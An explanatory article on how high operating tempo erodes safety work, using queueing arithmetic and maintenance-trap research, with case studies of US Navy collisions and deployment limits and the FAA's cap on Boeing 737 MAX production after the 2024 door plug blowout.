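# Operating tempo limits and safety in high-tempo organisations

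## How a high operating tempo can wear down safety

Operating tempo is the amount of activity per unit of time that an organisation demands of its people and equipment. *Optempo, Perstempo* (Garamone, 1999) explains that the US armed forces measure it by equipment use, in flying hours for aircraft, steaming days for ships and miles driven for tanks. American law defines the term more broadly, as the rate at which units take part in all military activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It treats personnel tempo, the time people spend on duty away from home, separately.

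Civilian organisations also have an operating tempo, such as the number of aircraft a factory finishes each month, flights a control centre handles each hour, or carcasses that pass an inspector each minute on a slaughter line. Governments and managers sometimes set a fixed limit on this rate after an accident, or because they fear one. The theory is that a sustained high tempo degrades the work of safety workers, who inspect, test, monitor or correct to catch failures before they do harm. Opponents argue that limits reduce output, that the number chosen is often arbitrary, and that people find ways around it.

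Whether a tempo is high or low depends on the pace of events and on staffing. The Department of the Interior's *Aviation Management in High Operational Tempo* (2024), a safety bulletin for the crews of firefighting aircraft, defines tempo as the speed and intensity of a crew's actions relative to those of the events around them. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) attributes the strain on American squadrons to an increase in missions in each of three decades while the force shrank.

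A surge is a burst of extra work that ends soon enough for people to rest and mechanics to catch up. Organisations get through surges by drawing on slack, the capacity they hold back from routine work. Under a sustained high tempo, routine work uses up the slack, so none is left. The line between the two is hard to set in weeks because it depends on whether the catching up ever happens. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies and found that it usually does not. Managers pushed for overtime to restart a failed production line and should then have gone back to prevention, but they had come to rely on overtime to meet their ordinary targets.

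### Four routes from tempo to harm

Fatigue is the most familiar way that a high tempo wears down safety. More work for the same number of people means longer shifts and fewer days off, and tired people notice less, pass on less information and skip steps. NLR's *Operational tempo and economic considerations affecting fatigue among maintenance personnel*, a 2017 note from the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes mechanics who work 56 days in a row before 28 days off. Habit adds to the problem. The firefighting bulletin warns that by late July many crews have been flying for months, and the hazards they meet every day begin to look normal. Urging people to be careful does little about either fatigue or habit. The NLR note cites an American trial of fatigue training for mechanics in which the benefit faded within six weeks. Fatigue also drives experienced people out, and their work falls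 on those who stay.

Deferred maintenance is repair or inspection postponed past its due date. A machine usually has to stop for maintenance, so a supervisor under pressure can raise today's output by leaving it running. Parts wear slowly, so at first nothing happens. During this interval, which Repenning and Sterman call a grace period, the plant gains running time and saves on maintenance. Later, yields fall and stoppages multiply.

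Training is lost in a similar way, because instructors who are needed on the flight line cannot teach at the same time. The Air Force told the Commission that it normally wants one trainer for every five or six trainee mechanics; in one maintenance field the ratio had slipped to one for every eight or nine. Operational work does not replace practice, either. Instructors on the C-5 transport aircraft said that pilots who came back to them after years in operational units had gained experience but had some of the weakest flying skills the instructors had seen. The effects of lost training can take a whole career cycle to appear, because they emerge when undertrained people become trainers themselves.

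A high tempo can also lead organisations to cut back on second checks, which add no output and usually find nothing wrong, so dropping them seems harmless. According to NLR, airline maintenance organisations under financial pressure have cut staff per aircraft, and a second person now spot-checks only 10 to 15% of the work for almost all tasks outside critical areas such as primary flight controls. At that rate, a mistake has at least an 85% chance of being in work that no second person checks.

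The evidence for these routes is broad but largely anecdotal. The Commission reviewed thousands of accident reports and visited more than 200 organisations, but its evidence on tempo comes mostly from town halls and round tables. It conceded that the services lack the data on personnel tempo needed for definitive conclusions about safety. Its witnesses also blamed erratic budgets, missing parts and paperwork. One Army pilot said the job was 5% flying and 95% administration, and an F-22 pilot described 12-hour days with hardly any flying. Both were overworked, although their units' tempo would have looked low if measured in flying hours.

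### Why the damage comes late and then quickly

A backlog of safety reviews shows how a modest rise in tempo can have a large effect. Suppose a team can complete 10 reviews a week and requests arrive at some lower average rate. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to its completion:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 8 arrivals a week the delay is half a week, with 9 it is one week, and with 9.5 it is two. Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5, which is less than a fifth, quadruples the delay and raises the average number of unfinished reviews from 4 to 19. Losing capacity has the same effect as adding work. If 9 requests arrive each week and a resignation cuts the team's capacity from 10 to 9.5, the delay doubles. With 10 arrivals and a capacity of 10, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing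 and has no stable average.

The formula assumes that the team handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate below capacity. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short ones and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution), that nobody turns a request away or gives up waiting, and that the queue has had time to settle. Real safety work doesn't meet most of these conditions. Requests that come on a timetable wait less than the formula predicts, and requests that come in bunches wait more, but waits still climb steeply near full capacity in most queues with irregular arrivals. Close to capacity, a queue can take months or even years to grow to its average length. This explains some of the lateness, because the first weeks at a higher tempo look better than later ones.

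The formula also treats capacity as fixed, but a maintenance department's capacity changes. Repenning and Sterman describe a loop in which a plant cuts planned maintenance and, after a while, more machines break down. Critical machines have to run again at once, so managers move mechanics from planned work to repairs. With less planned work, breakdowns rise further. Operators who are now behind on their orders become unwilling to release working machines for service, which causes more breakdowns. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The chemical company Du Pont discovered in 1991 that it was in one. It spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants were available 10 to 15% less.

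Managers in the trap have trouble seeing it. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager needs six more hours of productive work per person each week and applies pressure. People find two of those hours by taking shorter breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overrates the value of pressure by a factor of three.

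Restoring planned maintenance raises costs and reduces output before it saves money. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months of such a programme, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. At the Du Pont plants that took up a similar programme, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while they rose 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The size of the gain is open to doubt, because the plants were not randomly assigned to the programme and the Lima figures come largely from a participant's own presentations. It is easier to believe that results get worse before they improve, since a working machine has to come out of service before anyone can maintain it.

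Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, modelled a much faster collapse. In their computer simulation, people deal with interruptions, which are unplanned events that stop a task but that they already know how to handle. Unresolved interruptions pile up and create stress, which the authors define as the pace needed to clear the pile in time divided by the normal pace. Moderate stress makes people work faster, so the pile shrinks. Beyond a certain level, more stress makes them slower and more prone to error, so the pile grows and the added stress slows them further.

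When Rudolph and Repenning doubled the arrival rate for one simulated minute, the system recovered. When they raised it by 120% for one minute, people sped up at first, fell behind the normal arrival rate at about minute seven, and never caught up, even though the extra arrivals had long since stopped. The tipping point lies between those two shocks. If a system's ordinary load is already close to its maximum, a small shock is enough to tip it over. In another pair of runs with the same average load, the system survived the first but collapsed in the second, when the random variation in arrivals was doubled. Because output rises before it falls, people near the tipping point have just had good evidence that they can cope.

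This is an argument for fixed limits. Stopping to think takes time and attention that an overloaded team does not have, so a rule made in advance can do better than judgement on the spot. Rudolph and Repenning's example is the turnaround time on Everest, the hour at which climbers must head down whether or not they have reached the summit. However, the model is a simulation without measured data behind it, and psychologists dispute the curve that links stress to performance. Rudolph and Repenning defend the curve for crises that last minutes or hours, so applying it to a maintenance backlog that builds over months is only an analogy. They also accept that people need to step back and question the rules when the difficulty is a new kind of problem rather than the number of problems.

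The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a slower process in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He argued that managers press for efficiency, workers look for the least effort, and many small adjustments move daily practice towards the boundary of safe operation. Layers of defence hide this drift, because when one lapses the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in separate departments had made individually sensible choices about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, but none of them could see the combined effect. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift, which tests the account's logic but not whether it is true of real organisations.

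Rasmussen was wary of simply adding margin, since people under pressure adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. A published ceiling can partly do this if it is close to a real boundary. Some warning signs also appear before accidents. *What are staffing and workload?*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines, lists maintenance backlogs, late safety-critical tasks and rising overtime among the signs of understaffing, and warns that small changes can add up unnoticed.

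### Why accident counts mislead

To judge whether a tempo limit has made work safer, accidents need to be compared with exposure, the amount of activity during which an accident could happen. Dividing accidents by exposure gives a rate. Military aviation uses accidents per 100,000 flight hours, and *Osprey Aircraft*, a 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that this rate rises if an aircraft flies less but has the same number of accidents. The rate can rise even when accidents fall. For example, a hypothetical fleet has 10 accidents in a million flight hours, a rate of 1.0. A tempo limit then cuts flying to 800,000 hours, and accidents fall to 9. Fewer people have been hurt, which is a benefit, but the rate has risen to 1.125, so each hour of flying has become more dangerous, which the accident count alone would not show.

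Timing can also make limits look more effective than they are. Organisations tend to impose limits after a bad year, which is usually partly due to bad luck. Luck does not carry over, so the following year tends to be better whether or not anyone acts. This is called regression to the mean.

American military aviation offers a recent example. A Class A mishap is the most serious category of accident, involving a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* counted 54 in fiscal 2024, the most since 2018. PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* predicted in its headline that 2025 would be no better, but the 2025 total was 39. The Pentagon did not set up its task force until January 2026, after the number had fallen.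 If it had instead capped flying hours at the end of 2024, the drop would have made the cap look very effective.

A rough calculation shows that the fall from 54 accidents to 39 could be due to chance. If such accidents happened independently at a steady average of 46 or 47 a year, the yearly count would commonly differ from that average by about seven, and 54 and 39 are each only slightly further from it. Safety may also have improved, but two yearly counts are not enough to tell. A fair test compares the accident rate after a limit with the average of several earlier years or, better, with the rate over the same period in similar units that had no limit.

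### Three kinds of limit

A tempo limit is a fixed cap on an organisation's output or activity, such as aircraft built per month or flights per hour. An hours limit caps how long a person may work, regardless of how much they do in that time. A load limit caps the number of items, patients or systems one safety worker may handle.

Tempo limits, hours limits and load limits act on different parts of the problem, as the review team example shows. A tempo limit of 8 requests a week holds the average delay at half a week, as long as the team keeps its capacity of 10. If managers respond to the lighter load by moving a reviewer elsewhere, that benefit is lost. An hours limit reduces fatigue directly but doesn't change the pace of work, and without new staff it may lower capacity. If shorter weeks cut capacity from 10 reviews a week to 9.5 while 9 requests still arrive, the average delay doubles,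 unless rested reviewers work enough faster to make up the difference. A load limit ties the amount of work to the number of people. If an employer cannot hire and may not release anything unreviewed, it becomes a tempo limit in practice. If unreviewed work may go ahead, a load limit protects reviewers' attention, but work above the limit is released without any check.

Five questions bring out whether a given limit protects safety:

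1. What does the limit count? The thing counted should track the strain on safety work. Flying hours would have missed the F-22 pilot with the 12-hour days. The period matters as much as the unit, since an average over a month can conceal a terrible week.

2. What evidence does the number rest on? Someone may have measured how performance changes with load, or copied an existing practice, or split the difference in a negotiation. A limit can do some good even if its exact value is arbitrary, as a speed limit does, but then nobody can say whether a slightly higher one would be unsafe.

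3. Who may waive it? A waiver is official permission to exceed a limit. US law sets a threshold of 220 days deployed out of the previous 365, and lets the heads of the military departments waive it for reasons of national security. The Pentagon suspended the threshold on 8 October 2001 and, the Congressional Research Service reports, it was still suspended in May 2026. The Pentagon's own substitute, 400 days out of 730, allows a person to be away for an entire year without a break.

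4. How can people evade it? They can split a job in two, reclassify it, work off the record or move it to a place the limit does not reach. Repenning and Sterman found engineers who concealed serious design problems for fear of punishment, and a limit that punishes honest reporting invites the same behaviour.

5. What happened to safety? The answer needs a rate as well as a count, a comparison that allows for regression to the mean, and some account of where the work went. Accidents that move from a limited activity to an unlimited one do not show up in the limited activity's figures.

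## The US Navy from the 2017 collisions to 2026

In the summer of 2017 two American destroyers based in Japan collided with merchant ships nine weeks apart, and 17 sailors died. The Navy and GAO attributed the collisions partly to an operating tempo that had left crews too little time to train, sleep and repair their ships. The Navy then adopted new rules on fatigue and crewing, adding to its older limits on deployment length. Demand for its ships stayed high, and in fiscal 2026 the Navy had more serious accidents at sea and in the air than in any of the previous ten years.

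### Two collisions in one summer

The USS Fitzgerald was crossing a busy sea lane off Japan on the night of 17 June, in calm seas and clear visibility. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the officer in charge of the bridge expected to pass 1,500 yards ahead of an approaching merchant vessel, but the crew had not calculated how close the ships would come. Sailors in the combat information centre, the room that tracks nearby traffic, did not know that the container ship ACX Crystal was close by. The officer ordered a right turn, then changed her mind and called for more speed and a hard left turn. The junior officer who should have passed the order to the helm froze, and the ship began to respond only about 30 seconds before impact.

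The USS John S. McCain was about to pass through the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August. Its captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the speed at once, and told the crew to divide the two jobs between two consoles. While doing this, they accidentally moved the steering to the second console as well, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although the steering system never failed. In the confusion, steering control moved between stations four times in two minutes. A sailor slowed the left propeller shaft without noticing that the throttles had become unlinked. The right shaft stayed at its setting for 20 knots, and the difference between the shafts swung the ship into the path of the merchant ship Alnic MC.

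The review blamed both collisions mainly on poor seamanship and leadership, but strain on the fleet also affected who was on watch on the McCain. Three of the bridge crew were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which was under repair. The watch list showed them as qualified, but two had qualification dates that matched the day they came aboard, and they had done nothing to requalify on the McCain.

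Concern for the crew's rest also contributed to the collision. Two senior officers wanted the sea and anchor detail, the special team that a ship posts for confined waters, in place at 5:00. The captain delayed it until 6:00, partly to give the crew more sleep, and the ships collided at about 5:24. A limit on working hours can force the same choice between sleep and a fully staffed watch on any ship without spare crew.

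### How operations crowded out training

Unlike ships based in the United States, those in Japan did not have periods set aside for maintenance and training between deployments. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2017) says that its auditors found in 2015 that the schedules of cruisers and destroyers there had no dedicated training periods. Crews had to "squeeze training in when they could", GAO's John Pendleton said in testimony reported by The Maritime Executive. Repairs and upgrades were also taking longer, which further cut the time for training.

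By June 2017, 37% of these crews' warfare certifications had expired, more than five times the share two years earlier. Eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship. A certification records that a crew has shown it can do a particular kind of work, so an expired one ought to stop the crew from doing that work until it has trained again. The Navy's headquarters instead accepted a written "mitigation plan" for each lapse, and the ships kept sailing. Almost every plan listed lack of training time as the cause and a new training date as the remedy. The plans were in effect waivers, and no independent body checked them.

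The ships kept completing their missions, and headquarters took this as evidence that its earlier decisions had been right. The review also found a widespread belief that a busy ship must be proficient. Successful voyages hid the loss of practice, which is the drift that Rasmussen described.

Crew shortages and late repairs added to the load. The Navy had cut crews in the early 2000s, and GAO found that no proper analysis supported the cuts. The Navy later reversed some of them, but it still planned crews around a standard working week that understated sailors' hours and left out their work in port. Some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week. From fiscal 2011 to 2016, maintenance overran on 107 of 169 surface ships, which lost the Navy 6,603 days of operations, or about two months for each late ship. Other ships had to cover those days or leave the work undone.

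The Navy already knew about these problems. An internal assessment in 2009, the Balisle report, had linked smaller crews and shorter officer training to declining readiness. When GAO raised the risks of basing ships overseas in 2015, the Pentagon replied that the Navy knew about them and accepted them to provide more presence. By September 2017, the Pentagon had carried out one of GAO's 11 recommendations on these subjects. A separate Strategic Readiness Review similarly found that leaders had relaxed safety standards to meet operational and budget demands, and that the risk had built up. The U.S. Navy (2018) reported this finding to Congress.

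Tempo cannot be the whole explanation. The Navy had four serious accidents at sea in the Western Pacific in 2017, and only three involved ships based in Japan. In the fourth, in May, the cruiser Lake Champlain turned in front of a South Korean fishing boat. Its bridge team was inexperienced and used the radar badly, so weak basic training was not limited to the squadron with the worst schedule. Design also mattered, since bridge controls differed even between ships of the same class and the McCain had no posted instructions for transferring steering. A lapsed certification shows that a crew missed practice, but it does not prove that the practice would have prevented a collision. It plausibly would have in the McCain's case, because her sailors did not know which console was steering the ship.

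### Rules on sleep, crews and deployments

The review called on the Navy to cancel every existing mitigation plan until inspectors had checked each ship in Japan, and to create a permanent command there to train and certify crews. It also wanted "firebreaks", points at which falling standards would stop a ship from sailing. In December 2018, GAO credited the Navy with steps to fix training in the surface fleet, but found that the maintenance and staffing problems persisted. The U.S. Navy (2020) later told Congress that it had restored the firebreaks by balancing maintenance, training and operations better.

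The Navy issued a fatigue policy in 2017 and now says each sailor should have at least 7.5 hours a day available for sleep. This standard has better support than most limits on tempo, because the Navy's own data show that sailors become less effective after long periods without sleep. Compliance was poor. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimated from a 2020 survey that 14% of officers had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67% had slept five or less. Navy Times (2021) reported that most of the officers surveyed named workload and crew shortages as obstacles, and that some described "cultural resistance" to the new practices. By 2023 sailors in the surface fleet were averaging 5.25 hours of sleep.

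The sleep standard counts the time set aside for sleep, so a schedule can comply even when a sailor spends that time repairing a broken pump. In 2026, sailors back from the war with Iran told Military Times that they had worked far beyond their shifts until equipment ran again.

Crewing rules have a similar gap. The Navy's workload studies set the number of people a ship needs to operate safely, but GAO found in 2021 that the Navy routinely assigned fewer. The Navy then set crewing targets based on risk, though ships can still sail below them, and agreed to report crew sizes against the positions each ship requires. In its follow-up, GAO counted four of its eight recommendations as complete, but many ships were still short of people. Naval Surface Forces, the command responsible for surface ships, told Military Times (2023) that the average ship had 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017.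 It said in the same statement that the tempo "will continue to remain high", so the Navy was trying to make a high tempo bearable and had no plan to lower it.

Since 2014, the Optimized Fleet Response Plan has set a planned limit of one eight-month deployment in each ship's 36-month cycle, with the rest set aside for repair, training and standby. GAO found in 2016 that heavy demand had led the Navy to lengthen deployments and defer maintenance. Between fiscal 2014 and 2019, ships spent over 33,700 more days in maintenance than planned, equivalent to about 15 ships being unavailable for all six years.

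Pentagon policy also limits how soon a unit can deploy again. The policy, last revised in August 2025, sets a goal of three days at home for every day deployed. The Congressional Research Service reports that a ratio below two to one needs the Secretary's approval.

### Five months of a legal limit

The threshold of 220 days away in any 365 has hardly ever been able to stop a deployment. According to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the law took effect on 1 October 2000 and earlier days did not count, so no one could have exceeded 220 days before 9 May 2001. The Pentagon suspended the threshold only five months later, and the suspension is still in force. Congress added the two-year threshold, 400 days in 730, in 2003, during the suspension.

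The law provides two ways to exceed the limit. The first is an exception for a particular deployment, which the Secretary of Defense or a Senate-confirmed civilian official must approve. Before Congress tightened this rule in 2019, a general or admiral in the service member's chain of command could approve an exception. The second is a national security waiver, which can cover any group of people and needs no end date. A commander who cannot get an exception can still exceed the limit while a general waiver is in force.

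Since March 2020, Congress has required that anyone covered by a suspension be subject to some other "specific and measurable" threshold. The Pentagon's substitute keeps the two-year limit as policy and drops the one-year limit. Before this requirement, GAO's *Military Readiness* (2018) found that the Pentagon's policy set no threshold for total time away, that the services' own rules varied, and that the records were unreliable. The Pentagon has since revised its guidance to fix these problems.

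The law counts nights away from home, including those spent on exercises, so a sailor's 100-hour working week on a ship in its home port does not count towards the limit. The number of nights allowed has no obvious basis in safety either. The research that the Congressional Research Service summarises links deployments to strain on spouses and children, but finds no convincing effect on whether people stay in the service, and does not cover accidents. The limit is better understood as protection for family life, which may help safety indirectly if it keeps experienced people from burning out.

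Congress also created an allowance of up to $1,000 for each month in which a service member has been away for more than 191 consecutive days or 401 days in two years. The expense could restrain tempo even when a ban cannot, but the services can choose whether to pay the allowance. In 2004 the Pentagon regarded it as a peacetime measure and intended to ask Congress to abolish it.

The Navy extended the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford's deployment for operations in the Middle East. It ended in May 2026 after 326 days, the longest by an American carrier since the Vietnam War. The deployment ran nearly three months over the planned eight and exceeded the suspended threshold by 106 days. It could still comply with the Pentagon's substitute threshold if each sailor spent no more than 74 other days away within the two years, including exercises at sea before the deployment. The crew would need 652 days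 at home before leaving again to meet the minimum ratio of two to one, and 978 days to meet the goal.

### Why delayed repairs make a fleet look ready

Ships that stay at sea also count as ready. Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second-in-command, told a commission on the service's future that the Navy had "artificially high combat surge ready rates" because ships in the Middle East had not yet gone into maintenance. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Sees a Big Bill Coming Due for Extended Overseas Deployments* reports his warning that the shipyards would not be able to handle the work when those ships came home.

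In a hypothetical fleet of nine carriers, each needs one year in a shipyard out of every three. The yards have room for three at a time, so six carriers are normally available. If the Navy postpones repairs on two of the three carriers that are due and keeps them at sea for another year, eight are available, and readiness appears to have risen by a third. The following year, those two need repair along with the next three. Only four carriers are then available, and two of the five that need repair have to wait for a berth. This example optimistically assumes that the extra year at sea caused no extra wear.

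Kilby said that to redeploy a carrier that returns worn and late, the Navy sorts the work by urgency, postpones some repairs and skips upgrades. The carrier then begins its next deployment with deferred maintenance, as in the capability trap. He wanted the Navy to show decision-makers what an extension would cost two years later, so that they would "see that and sign that bill". This is hard because the people who extend a deployment may have changed jobs by the time a shipyard finds out the cost.

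### Four accidents around one carrier

The USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts were deployed from September 2024 to May 2025, and the deployment is mostly known for a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. During it, the group lost three F/A-18 fighters and the carrier hit a merchant ship, but nobody died. The Navy released its investigations in December 2025, and CBS News' *Intense operations against Houthis played into Truman Strike Group accidents, Navy finds* put the combined cost of the incidents at about $164 million.

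In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One crew ejected, and the other saw a missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. In February 2025 the Truman collided with a merchant ship near the Suez Canal. A hit about 100 feet further forward would have struck a compartment where 120 sailors were sleeping. In April an F/A-18 went overboard during a sharp turn to evade a Houthi missile, and in May another was lost when the arresting wire meant to stop it on landing failed.

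The investigations linked tempo most directly to the May accident, describing the wire failure as occurring during a "significantly stressful deployment". Operation Rough Rider, the intense phase of the campaign, ran from 15 March to 6 May. Aircraft flew on 52 days, including one stretch of 72 hours without a break, and carried out more than 1,000 strikes. However, the immediate cause in May was an equipment failure, and in April the ship was under attack.

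Rough Rider cannot account for the friendly fire or the collision, because both happened before it began, the friendly fire nearly three months before. The investigations' overall recommendations are more relevant to these two accidents. They mainly urged crews to follow Navy procedures more closely, especially in combat, which is a matter of training and command. A Navy official said that all four accidents were avoidable. Kilby said the Navy had held people to account, but it redacted the passages showing who they were and what action it took, so outsiders cannot tell how much it blamed individual commanders.

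Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, gives tempo a larger role. In Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*, he argued that the long deployment wore out people and equipment, including the non-slip coating on the deck, and called the link to the accidents "fairly obvious". He also pointed out that more flying gives more chances for an accident. Wear and greater exposure both fit the spring of 2025, and four quite different accidents in one strike group are too few to distinguish between them. The timing of the first two accidents also counts against tempo as a common cause.

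### The accident figures for 2024 to 2026

The table gives the Navy's Class A mishaps by fiscal year (October to September), excluding those of the Marine Corps. The 2024 figures come from Naval Safety Command (2025), and the 2025 figures and ten-year average come from Naval Safety Command (2026). The 2026 counts are year-end totals from a report by the aviation news site AVweb.

| Fiscal year | Aviation mishaps | Per 100,000 flight hours | Afloat mishaps | Per 100 ships |
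|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | 1.15 | 10 | 3.38 |
| 2025 | 12 | 1.60 | 7 | 2.36 |
| 2026 | 16 | about 2.2 | 11 | about 3.7 |
| Average, 2016 to 2025 | 10.7 | 1.31 | 5.8 | 1.96 |

The two rates for 2026 are estimates. The official rates were 2.12 and 4.14 by 25 August, and the estimates assume that flying continued at the same pace and the fleet stayed the same size until the end of September. The counts may also change. The Navy first reported 14 aviation and 5 afloat mishaps for 2025, then revised them to 12 and 7. Neither version includes the jet lost from the Truman in April, because the Navy classed it as a combat loss. Excluding combat losses makes sense when an enemy causes the damage, but it also leaves some of the harm from a wartime tempo out of the safety figures.

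The Navy's report for 2026 lists no root cause for the rise in accidents, according to WVTF's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air*, although Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, has warned that the pace of deployments is affecting sailors and equipment. Stars and Stripes (2026) noted that the totals for 2025 also came without an explanation.

More flying probably does not explain the rise in aviation accidents from 12 to 16. The official rates imply that the Navy flew slightly less, about 660,000 hours by late August 2026 compared with about 675,000 by the same date in 2025. There were 11 crashes of crewed aircraft in flight in each year. The whole increase came from accidents on the ground, which rose from one to three, and from drone accidents, which rose from none to two. Tired mechanics could explain more ground accidents, but three accidents are too few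 to prove it. Some of the flight accidents had no connection with war, such as the crash of two EA-18G Growlers at an airshow in May 2026.

The change at sea is larger and began earlier. The Navy had 25 afloat mishaps in the six years from 2016 to 2021, about four a year, and 44 in the five years since, almost nine a year. A difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase began well before the Truman's campaign or the war with Iran, so neither can have started it. The figures include the civilian-crewed supply ships of Military Sealift Command, which had five of the ten afloat mishaps in 2024. Rising prices may explain some of the increase, because damage that once cost $2 million to repair can now exceed the fixed $2.5 million threshold.

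The Navy had 15 afloat mishaps in the four years after the 2017 reforms, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The numbers were small, the fatigue policy was widely ignored in that period, and regression to the mean would predict a drop after an unusually bad year. The counts are also a poor measure of severity. For example, the Navy recorded five afloat mishaps in fiscal 2017, the year of the Fitzgerald and McCain collisions, and five the year before.

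The Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025, and Air & Space Forces Magazine found that its numbers were still falling in late May 2026, three months into the war with Iran. A country can evidently fight a war without every service's accident record getting worse, which is a reason to look for causes particular to the Navy. The comparison is rough, because Air Force crews, unlike sailors, do not live for ten months on the machines they maintain.

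### Waivers in war and in peace

The case for exceeding limits in wartime is serious. A navy exists to accept danger so that worse things do not happen, and a carrier that goes home on schedule may leave other ships and people exposed. The Navy has few carriers to replace it. An admiral told Congress in 2013 that the service was "an 11-carrier Navy in a 15-carrier world", and it still has 11. When the USS George Washington went to the Middle East in the summer of 2026, apparently to relieve the USS Abraham Lincoln, it left the western Pacific without an American carrier.

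A rigid limit on one ship's deployment can also shift its missions to a ship that is less prepared. In February 2026 the destroyer Truxtun collided with a supply ship shortly after leaving Norfolk. The Navy had sent the destroyer out again just after it returned from another deployment. An experienced crew in its ninth month of deployment may be safer than a crew that has had no time to train or repair its ship. A limit on deployment length therefore works only if there are enough ships or someone is willing to refuse missions. Fozzie Miller, a retired vice admiral who commanded the Fifth Fleet, told Military Times that the choice was between more carriers and a lower tempo.

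These arguments justify waivers for emergencies, but most of the Navy's waivers have been for other purposes. The suspension of the 220-day threshold began with an emergency in 2001 and has lasted for 25 years, including long stretches with no major war. Before the 2017 collisions, the ships in Japan were patrolling, exercising with allies and showing presence, not fighting, and the Pentagon waived their training for this work. A waiver meant to allow a surge should end and be followed by time for rest and repair.

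By that test the Navy's limits have restrained very little. The general suspension removed the legal threshold for everyone at once, so no one had to justify the Ford's 326 days. The mitigation plans renewed automatically each time a training date slipped. Sleep and crewing standards had no formal waiver, but commanders routinely missed them and still sailed, with the same effect. Only the ratio of time at home has a more demanding design, since each exception goes to the Secretary. Even that rule restrains admirals more than it does an administration that wants the ships to stay. When reporters asked President Trump about families' worries over the length of the Lincoln's deployment, he said it was "not nearly long enough".

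A limit that commanders can waive may still be useful as a measure. Because the 220-day threshold still exists, the Congressional Research Service could tell Congress that the Ford was going to exceed it, and lawmakers can ask why. The waiver would be harder to use if it covered one named ship, expired on a fixed date and included a reserved place in a shipyard. The person signing it would then be accepting in advance the consequences Kilby described. The law already requires something similar for individual exceptions, each of which needs a senior civilian's approval, but the general suspension has made those approvals unnecessary since 2001.

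## The limit on Boeing 737 production after the 2024 door plug blowout

In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), America's aviation regulator, limited production of the model to 38 aircraft a month while Boeing dealt with its quality problems. Boeing could not waive this limit, whereas the Navy can waive its own. The FAA has since approved increases to 42 and then 47. Boeing reports less faulty work, but for most of the limit's first 21 months it was building fewer aircraft than the FAA allowed.

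### How an aircraft left the factory without four bolts

Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024 when its left door plug came off at about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel that closes an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. The cabin lost pressure, and seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months earlier. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs how this happened at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington.

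On 1 September 2023, workers inspecting the fuselage found five faulty rivets next to the door plug. Other workers fitted insulation the same day, although Boeing's sequence required the inspection to be finished first. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, was responsible for the rivets. One of its contract mechanics signed them off as replaced on 6 September, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. The rivets stayed unrepaired for almost two more weeks while the aircraft moved down the line and other crews installed panels and seats around the unfinished area. Boeing calls a job that misses its place in the sequence "travelled work".

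Workers had to remove the bolts and open the plug to reach the rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which lists the steps for reinstalling the parts and requires an inspector to check them. Somebody opened the plug on or just before the morning of 18 September without creating this record. The only door mechanic with long experience of plugs was on leave, and none of the door team on duty had ever opened one. The next evening, when nobody from the door team was at work, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. An inspector then signed off the rivet job from the paperwork, without looking at the aircraft. By then wall panels hid the plug. The NTSB never found out who had opened or closed it.

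Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long, and more of it covered when workers did not need a record than when they did. Boeing revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and the FAA accepted each of Boeing's fixes, but workers still removed parts without records. The FAA had only five inspectors on the 737 programme. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton but did not mention the removal instruction in any of them, although the agency had dealt with 16 cases involving it across Boeing's factories since 2018.

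Boeing made about 52 737s a month before 2018, fewer than 10 at the low point of the pandemic, and between 30 and 38 before the accident. The NTSB did not conclude that Boeing was building too fast. To increase production after the pandemic low, Boeing hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30% in a decade. Boeing never assessed the risk of this change. New mechanics learned on the job from experienced colleagues, so rapid hiring strained training even though output was well below its earlier peak.

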